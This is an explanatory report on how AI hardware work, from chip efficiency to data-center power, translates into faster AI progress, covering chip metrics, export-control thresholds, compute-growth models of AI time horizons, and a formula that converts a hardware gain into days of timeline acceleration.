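# AI hardware research and AI timelines: how to judge whether an engineering project speeds up capabilities

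## What is being asked: hardware, compute and AI timelines

AI hardware means the specialized chips used to build and run AI systems, the memory and wiring around them, and the data centers that power and cool them. Better hardware makes computation cheaper or more plentiful, and AI systems have reliably become more capable as developers used more computation. Some of the people who design, fund or regulate hardware worry that advanced AI could do great harm, so they have reason to ask how a given hardware project affects when such AI arrives.

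An engineer with a job offer from a company designing a more efficient AI chip might want to know, before she signs, whether the work would make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

Her question is too vague to answer as it stands. "More efficient" might mean fewer joules per operation, fewer dollars per operation, or more operations from the same piece of silicon, and these do not matter equally to a company that runs AI models. "Closer" also needs a point of comparison. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level of capability, and acceleration means bringing that date forward compared with what would otherwise have happened. If AI able to do any office job would arrive in June 2030 without her chip and in May 2030 with it, the chip would accelerate AI by a month. But if a rival would have shipped an equivalent chip in the same quarter, the acceleration may be close to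 zero, however good her design is.

### What counts as AI hardware

*AI hardware*, a 2023 review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes AI chips from accelerators, which people often conflate. An AI chip is a semiconductor specialized for the calculations common in AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In the review, an accelerator is the larger piece of equipment that holds such chips; one Nvidia model contains eight H100s. AI hardware includes both, plus other equipment such as the links between chips.

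Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, names three critical inputs to a finished AI chip. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the logic die and feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a shared base. Epoch AI estimates that logic made up only 13–14% of component spending on AI chips from the four big designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) in 2024 and 2025, while memory's share reached 63% by the end of that period.

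Advanced packaging can add substantially to the gains from better chip manufacturing. I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* quotes Tony Huang, a semiconductor analyst who compared an older manufacturing process with one of the newest. In his comparison, better manufacturing alone multiplies the computing power that fits in a given chip area by about 80, and adding advanced packaging raises that figure to about 320. Huang also says AI chips run into "walls" in memory, communication between components, power and heat.

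Communication becomes a problem because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results, and chips sit idle while they wait for data from others. Power and heat become problems at the scale of the building. The largest known AI data center in mid-2026 was built by Amazon for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI, it had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs, or about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing. An engineer who improves cooling or power delivery is also working on AI hardware, even if she doesn't design chips.

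### What the chips do

Compute is the amount of computation available or used, measured in operations. AI companies use it for several purposes, and a hardware project may help with one purpose far more than the others.

Training produces a model by processing enormous amounts of data on chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips running for months. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient at this work than general-purpose processors, and that a thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of ordinary progress in those processors.

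Experimental compute is the compute researchers use to test ideas before and between the main training runs. Epoch AI examined spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of spending on research and development compute at all three. Experiments' share of the actual computation is somewhat lower than their share of spending, because chips sit idle while researchers debug failed jobs but stay busy during a final run. Even so, a chip poorly suited to giant training runs could speed up AI research if it made small experiments cheap.

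Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. It brings in revenue, and companies also use it to generate synthetic data for training later models. In 2023, 80,000 Hours described another use, running AI systems that do AI research, as speculative. Since then, AI has taken over a growing share of that research at the leading companies, so it has become harder to separate compute that serves customers from compute that improves the next model. All these uses compete for one budget. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI's came to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times the year before.

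### Measuring a chip

A chip's performance is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. Most of the arithmetic in AI consists of multiply-accumulates, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Manufacturers count each one as two operations and quote speeds in trillions of operations per second. These speeds are not directly comparable, because chips store numbers in formats of different widths. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time.

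Total processing performance, or TPP, corrects for this by multiplying peak operations per second by the bit width of the number format. The measure comes from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

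where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the 2 follows the industry's habit of counting each as two operations. A chip reaches the rule's main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip handles several widths, the highest score counts. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* gives a worked case: AMD's MI325X does 1,300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 20,800.

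Because of this correction, the TPP of the engineer's chip would not change if the chip gained all its speed by halving the bits used for each number. But a developer whose model tolerates the lower precision would finish the same job in about half the time.

TPP also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, and IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that the H200 is better at inference only because it has six stacks of newer memory where the H100 has five of an older kind. Someone who judged hardware projects by TPP would score the work that went into the H200 at zero. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China, instead of near-automatic refusal, if a chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

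Regulators have had trouble with single numbers before. Their first chip controls, in 2022, also set a threshold for the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed under it. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, the Bureau dropped that threshold a year later and introduced performance density. This is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies, and it roughly indicates how modern a chip is. None of these figures measures how a chip performs on a real job, which depends on software, the network around it and the model it runs.

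Price-performance is the computing performance that one dollar of hardware buys, which Epoch AI calculates as total processing performance (TPP) per dollar. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much.

Performance per dollar can change without any engineering. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on H100s bought a quarter more performance at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, in constant dollars, because the price had fallen. The ratio also depends on who is buying. Epoch AI puts Google's TPU v6e at almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but warns that the comparison overstates the TPU's advantage, because Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge while H100 customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

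For the engineer, the main problem is that these are purchase prices. A chip that matches its predecessor in cost and speed but uses a third less electricity has the same price-performance. Yet in a data center limited by its power supply, it would let the operator install 50% more chips.

### Three questions in one

The engineer's worry involves three questions. Does the project bring AI capabilities forward? Does it help make AI safer? Is it worse for powerful AI to arrive earlier?

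The three questions call for different kinds of evidence. Whether the chip brings capabilities forward depends on engineering and markets: who would buy it, what they would run on it, what else limits them, and whether a competitor would have supplied a similar chip anyway. People who disagree about the dangers of AI could still agree on all of that. Whether the chip helps safety depends on what it lets people do that they could not do before. A chip that lets an outside inspector confirm what a data center has been running might help a good deal, but if it is also faster than its predecessor, it would bring capabilities forward too. Whether earlier AI is worse depends on the state of the world when powerful AI arrives and on whether people would use extra years beforehand to prepare, whichever chip is being judged.

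Whether a project is intended for safety, whether it accelerates AI, and whether it is harmful are separate questions. People who conflate them tend to overlook that safety work can still accelerate AI, and that accelerating AI is not necessarily harmful. If the engineer works out that her chip would bring powerful AI forward by a week, she still needs to judge how much harm that would do and what benefits the chip offers before she can decide whether to take the job.

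### Earlier versions of the question

In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen asked how someone could slow hardware progress on purpose. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The essay considers the danger of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. Some writers regarded emulation as untrustworthy and potentially catastrophic. Estimates of the computing power it would require ranged from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) written from scratch might need as much, or far less if somebody found the right algorithms. Slower hardware would therefore make emulations less likely to come first.

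By that logic, an engineer in 2012 who feared AGI more than emulations had no strong reason to stay out of chip design, and might even have seen faster chips as a way to get emulations first. This part of the argument is weaker now, because the AI that has since been developed relies little on brain scanning and needs enormous amounts of compute.

The essay's case for feasibility rests on chip factories, or fabs. Fewer than fourteen companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the price of a new fab had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. Gwern argued that such plants are too few, too large and too expensive to hide, so a government or a coalition of governments could regulate them. (Gwern dismissed violence by private groups as futile, and predicted that no state would ever attack fabs to delay AGI.)

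In the essay, Gwern uses hard drives as evidence that disruption has lasting effects. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit a region with a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity. Gwern estimated that they set the long decline in storage prices back by two years, then made dated predictions to see whether the industry would catch up. It did not catch up. The forecast for August 2013 was 40 gigabytes per dollar, but the actual figure was about 23. Gwern points out that the industry was also merging down to three manufacturers in those years, so the floods can't explain the whole shortfall. Still, the episode is evidence against the assumption that a delayed technology soon returns to its old trend.

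In the essay, Gwern declines to argue that anyone should do this. Slower chips would mean slower economic growth, which leads to more deaths in poor countries, and he writes that justifying the policy would take a very solid case, "a case I cannot make nor will make here." The computer scientist Anthony Berglas had earlier gone further and proposed a moratorium on faster computers, modeled on controls on nuclear fuel. He later changed his mind about whether it could work.

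In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether faster hardware progress is a good thing, a question Gwern had set aside. When the United States began to control advanced chips in 2022, it aimed to limit who gets them.

By 2023, the question had become a practical one for people choosing careers. In an 80,000 Hours review that year, Erich Grunewald recommended expertise in AI hardware as a way to reduce AI risk. Hardware is a promising thing to regulate because advanced AI requires it, it is physical and countable, and its supply chain is concentrated. People who understand it can forecast AI progress, design ways to monitor large training runs, or build prototypes of security features for chips. Few were doing this work with catastrophic risk in mind. Grunewald estimated that 3 to 12 people worked full-time on forecasting and 10 to 20 on the rest of the field.

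The same review warns that hardware work could speed up AI by making chips cheaper or more effective, and that the impact of a job in industry could be "ambiguous or even negative." But it also suggests that newcomers with the right degree gain experience in industry, at companies like Nvidia, before moving into policy. This is very nearly the engineer's situation. Whether the advice is good depends on how much one person's years at a chip company speed up AI, which the review does not quantify.

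## How a better chip leads to more capable AI

Suppose the engineer takes the job, and her team finds a way to cut a chip's electricity use by a third. Before this improves any AI model, designers have to build the idea into a complete chip, a factory has to mass-produce it, an AI company has to buy and install it, and the company's staff have to use the extra computation to improve a model. The gain can shrink or disappear at any of these steps, and the process may take years.

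### From the laboratory to the data center

A laboratory result usually concerns one component under controlled conditions. The component may depend on a material that chip factories can't handle, or it may work in a handful of samples but fail too often in mass production. Even if it can be mass-produced, how much it improves a finished chip depends on its share of the chip's energy use or running time. If multiplier circuits use 30% of a chip's energy, multipliers that need half as much save 15% of the chip's energy. Faster arithmetic may save very little time on a chip that is idle most of the time until data arrives from memory. Programmers may also have to rewrite the software that runs on the chip before anyone benefits.

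Manufacturing adds delay, because customers get improvements in batches. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the price-performance of AI chips has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. An improvement that misses one generation's design deadline has to wait for the next, and shortages of memory or packaging may then limit how many chips the factory can make.

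It also matters who buys the chips, because a chip that a company uses to filter spam does little directly for the next leading model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is probably still under half when Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta are included.

Once bought, the chips need a building with power and cooling, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, while hardware improvements typically take years because of manufacturing and construction.

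An installed chip may add more or less capacity than its rated speed suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that also counts memory and the links between chips.

### What companies do with the extra compute

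The most direct use of a better chip is a larger training run. Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 because developers used more chips, better chips and longer runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by about 40% a year, which accounts for around a third of the scaling since 2018, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers would reach that limit around 2027. To keep up the pace after that, they would need more chips or faster ones, so a given hardware gain could matter more.

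Researchers have measured fairly well how much a larger training run improves capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its estimates imply a gain of about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. The best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. A shortage of data could stop larger runs from improving capability. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers can get around the shortage most easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's attempts and the model can learn from them.

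Epoch AI found that most spending on research compute goes to experiments and other exploratory work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that final training runs took 9.6% of the money at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. For the two Chinese developers, they compared the spending reported in stock-market filings with estimates of what the released models had cost to train. The estimates are very uncertain. For example, a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Still, final training runs took a minority of the spending at companies of very different sizes. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute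 in the year examined, MiniMax $141 million and Z.ai $216 million.

Some of those experiments find better algorithms. Researchers measure this progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from a 1.5-fold reduction a year, for small training runs, to a tenfold one. Multiplying training compute by this efficiency gain gives "effective compute." *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), breaks its growth of about elevenfold a year into 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from larger investment and threefold from algorithms. Hardware supplies only a sixth of that growth on a logarithmic scale, but this understates its contribution if better algorithms come out of experiments that run on chips.

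Cheaper inference can also increase a company's budget for compute. If the engineer's chip lets a company answer more queries from the same power supply, the company can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such effects are already under way, but current revenue funds only part of AI research. In December 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion for that year, and Epoch AI infers expenses of $9.7 billion. Investors cover the difference, so lower running costs affect a company's budget partly by changing what investors expect.

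Finally, chips supply research labor, because companies use them to run AI agents that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI was doing 26% of research and development work by August 2026 with people giving only broad oversight, up from 1% in March. The agents still need people for some work. GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, assuming the AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

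### A model that ties capability to compute

To determine how strongly compute drives capability, researchers need a measure of capability with natural units. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs to complete tasks at which the agent would succeed half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

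Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the time horizon to compute with two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F is some smooth function. It treats algorithms and compute as interchangeable: doubling the efficiency of training does as much for the horizon as doubling the compute. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

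dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which efficiency rises, and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as the easy ones run out. The equation has no term for researchers, so in this model only compute limits algorithmic progress.

The main result follows in four steps.

1. Divide the second equation by A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ / A^β.
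2. Let E grow at a steady rate. If A lags behind, the fraction rises and A speeds up. If A runs ahead, the fraction falls and A slows down. A therefore settles at the growth rate that keeps the fraction constant, which is λ/β times the growth rate of E.
3. Effective compute is A times C, so its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates. The horizon grows at γ times that sum, where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.
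4. Assume a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Then C and E both grow as fast as the total, and

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over those years. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a horizon that used to double every seven months would take fourteen months to double.

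The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much a better chip would lengthen the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use a value of about 0.95 for λ/β. Suppose better chips gave an AI company 50% more compute for every purpose. Larger training runs alone would lengthen the horizon by about 20%, since 1.5^0.454 is 1.20. Once the extra experiments had improved the algorithms, the total gain would approach 43%. An estimate that counted only the larger training runs would therefore miss nearly half of the effect.

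To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share their training algorithms and differ mainly in compute. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, which gave them 30 data points. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark (R² = 0.906).

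The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of data, so the ratio of data to model size changed from one model to the next. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training result, R² rose to 0.949. The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but two model families are a small sample, and many other theories also predict a constant γ. A slightly bent curve fits better still, with an R² of 0.972, and implies that extra compute yields smaller gains as models grow.

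Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, and assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend in compute continued. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the bending curve is right, the delays are longer. One-week tasks at 50% reliability, for example, come seven years late instead of two.

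Because the second equation leaves out researchers, the model rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough to go from roughly human-level to far beyond it without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their forecast as valid only until such a takeoff begins. In an appendix they add human researchers as a second input, and halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation gives labor a weight of 0.67, but the number comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where it is the weight of compute. Switching the weights would bring the cut even closer to 50%. Adding human researchers therefore changes the result little, but OpenAI's headcount grows by only about 60% a year, and a workforce of AI agents could grow much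 faster.

### Checking the model against 2026 data

The forecast dates from November 2025, and METR revised its measurements two months later using a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196.5 days, almost unchanged, but lowers the estimate for models since 2023 from 165.3 days to 130.8. Part of that drop occurred because the new tasks lowered METR's time horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones.

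A doubling every 130.8 days means that the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.6-fold on the longer trend. The model can account for that only if the exponential growth rate of compute also rose by half, for example from fivefold a year to elevenfold. Epoch AI's data show no such rise. Training compute has grown at a steady fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since. Neither figure measures research compute directly, but both make strict proportionality look doubtful. The most likely explanation is a change in algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, non-reasoning models advanced by 6 points a year, less than half the rate of progress since reasoning models appeared. The model's equation for algorithmic progress is smooth, so it can't represent a jump like that.

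The dates also look late. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, at around 12 hours. A forecaster had given a median guess of 24 hours for the end of the year, but conceded within months, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that this was too low. If a working month is about 170 hours, getting there from 12 hours takes fewer than four doublings. The horizon would reach a month in mid-2027 at the faster rate and in early 2028 at the slower one. Both dates are before 2029, the forecast if compute growth does not slow.

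This extrapolation starts from an uncertain measurement. METR has few very long tasks and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the best models had reached 16 hours by May 2026. The 2026 data also can't be used to test the forecasting model's main prediction. The model projects that OpenAI's compute will grow at nearly its old rate until about 2028, so the scenarios with and without a slowdown look almost the same in 2026. The data do count against the assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows.

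### Can research labor replace compute?

If better ideas and more careful planning can make up for fewer experiments, a company with a large enough AI workforce could keep improving its algorithms on the chips it already has, and a faster chip would matter less. But if every idea needs a trial that uses a lot of computing power, extra researchers would have to wait for chips, and a faster chip would ease the shortage that limits progress.

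Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another. Inputs are substitutes when it is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from the wages, headcounts and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On this reading of the data, the elasticity is 2.58, which means compute and researchers replace each other easily.

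The answer reverses if research depends on experiments nearly as large as the leading training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate is then −0.10, not statistically different from zero, which implies that a company would gain nothing by doubling its researchers without running more large experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for large experiments could be badly wrong.

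In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought argues that compute will hold back research less than economic models suggest. It starts from a standard formula in which compute limits the speed of research. With the elasticity that economists find in American manufacturing, about 0.7, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold. Forethought finds this implausibly low. Eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be, without any help from AI, if everyone in the field were as good as its best people, and their median answer was already six times. The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter.

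Forethought also argues that compute matters to research only because it is used to run experiments. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Forethought answers the objection that only near-frontier experiments count by arguing that the number of these the world could run fell sharply over ten years, while algorithmic progress did not slow. It estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

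The reply about those ten years assumes that research produced the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that much of it came from scale. By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The big gains came from innovations that help more as compute grows, above all the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their tests, it was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Two such changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, make up 88% of the gains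 they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If that is right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is the delayed effect of buying more chips, and it would fade if the supply of compute stopped growing. A and C in the model of Whitfill and colleagues would also not be separate quantities, since the efficiency of an algorithm depends on how much compute the developer has. But the 88% depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and leading models have many thousands of times more. The Transformer also had a clear lead at small scale, so a researcher with few chips could have discovered it, though she would have underestimated its value.

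Much of the quantitative dispute is about whether compute counts as an input to research. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill of the returns to research, which measure how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If the returns are above 1, a fully automated research program would keep accelerating. The estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and Chan and colleagues calculate that, with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill also calculate what happens if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and can't grow. That divides the returns by three, to between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, and the acceleration dies out. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much their output changes. Testing this at the scale of the leading models would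 require a leading company's chips, so very few organizations could do it.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close AI companies are to progress that accelerates without more compute or staff. In their model, that requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated. But the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

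Hardware would still matter after crossing that threshold, because AI researchers run on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can employ is its inference compute, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and divided by the compute each researcher needs. A chip that halves the cost of supplying inference would therefore increase that number, even if it were never used for experiments. But the chip would account for a smaller share of the total gain if software were improving many times faster than hardware.

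## Turning a hardware gain into days or months

Suppose the engineer's chip gives its buyers 10% more computing power for each dollar. Without her chip, the industry would have reached any given level of compute a little later. How much later depends on how fast compute is growing anyway and how much of the world's chip spending goes to chips like hers.

### How fast compute and chips improve

Three growth rates from the trends dashboard that Epoch AI updated in November 2026 are enough for a first estimate. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, and doubles every 5.2 months. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 and doubles every 9 months. Price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023 and doubles every 1.7 years.

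The price-performance figure is an average over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where Σ means adding up over all the chips, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. This amounts to averaging the chips' individual price-performance, with each chip weighted by its share of that quarter's spending. A bargain that few companies buy hardly moves the average.

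The average rose in spurts because of the weights. In the table, an H100 at its 2025 price has a price-performance of 1, and the spending shares and overall averages are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, Q2 2024 | Share of spending, Q2 2024 | Performance per dollar, Q4 2025 | Share of spending, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.31 | 10% | – | – |
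| Nvidia H100/H200 | 0.89 | 70% | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | – | – | 1.76 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | – | – | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.21 | 0.5% | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | – | – | 5.88 | 3% |
| All others | 1.57 | 19% | 2.42 | 15% |
| Average | 0.98 | | 2.32 | |

A chip's speed doesn't change once it is on sale, so the average moves mainly when buyers switch to a different chip. Until mid-2024, buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and H200, and the average rose by only 6% a year. It rose sharply when the two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, went from nothing to 79% of spending by the end of 2025.

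Some of the rise had little to do with engineering. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US export rules, and without it the average in mid-2024 would have been about 8% higher. When H20 sales nearly stopped in 2025, the average went up.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 1.36 to 1.66. The interval is wide because the fit uses only 12 quarters and most of the rise came from a single change of generation. Comparing the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives about 1.4-fold growth a year. Genewein and colleagues report that compute per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, so 1.49 is a reasonable figure to plan with, though three years of data alone are not enough to establish it.

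### Hardware's share of the growth

Compute grows because companies spend more on chips and because each dollar buys more computing power. These two factors multiply, so we can calculate each one's share of the growth by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Price-performance grows by a factor of 1.49 and training compute by a factor of 5. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.399 and 1.609, so better price-performance accounts for 0.399/1.609, or about 25%, of the growth in training compute. Newly sold compute grows by a factor of 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.916, so hardware's share of that growth is about 44%. Across Epoch AI's interval for price-performance, the first share ranges from 19% to 31% and the second from 34% to 55%.

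Hardware accounts for a smaller share of the first trend only because spending on the largest training runs has grown so quickly. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that this spending grows about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI estimates directly for training costs. The same division for newly sold chips implies that spending on them grows about 1.7-fold a year. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, or between 1.5- and 1.6-fold a year.

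These calculations combine trends from different periods, which could distort the shares. For newly sold chips, we can measure both trends over the same period. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, computing power grew 2.9-fold a year and price-performance about 1.7-fold. Hardware's share is then 48%, so combining different periods makes little difference for these chips.

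An older analysis by Epoch AI divides the growth in training compute since 2018 differently, into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold). Faster chips account for about 27% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This share is based on speed and the 25% on price-performance, so one doesn't confirm the other. A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much counts as progress in the older analysis but doesn't improve price-performance.

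### A formula for a one-time gain

A single improved design usually raises compute once by a fixed proportion and leaves the growth rate unchanged, which is called a level effect. A tool that makes every later chip improve faster needs a different calculation. Converting a one-time gain into days takes four steps.

1. Without the project, compute grows by a factor of G each year, so after t years it is G^t times its starting level.
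2. The project raises performance per dollar by a fraction g on chips that receive a share s of spending. If everyone spends the same amount as before, this multiplies total compute by 1 + s × g.
3. The industry then reaches any given level of compute T years early, where T is the time that ordinary growth would have needed to supply the same increase: G^T = 1 + s × g.
4. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

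T = ln(1 + s × g) / ln(G)

For a 10% gain on every AI chip in the world, s is 1 and g is 0.1. The logarithm of 1.1 is 0.0953. If compute grows fivefold a year, dividing by 1.609, the logarithm of 5, gives 0.059 years, or 22 days. If it grows 2.5-fold, dividing by 0.916, the logarithm of 2.5, gives 0.104 years, or 38 days. If the improved chips receive only 5% of spending, total compute rises by 0.5%, and the shift is one to two days.

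| Gain in performance per dollar | Share of spending | Shift if G = 5 | Shift if G = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.1 days | 2.0 days |
| 50% | 5% | 5.6 days | 9.8 days |
| 10% | 100% | 22 days | 38 days |
| 50% | 100% | 92 days | 162 days |
| 100% | 100% | 157 days | 276 days |

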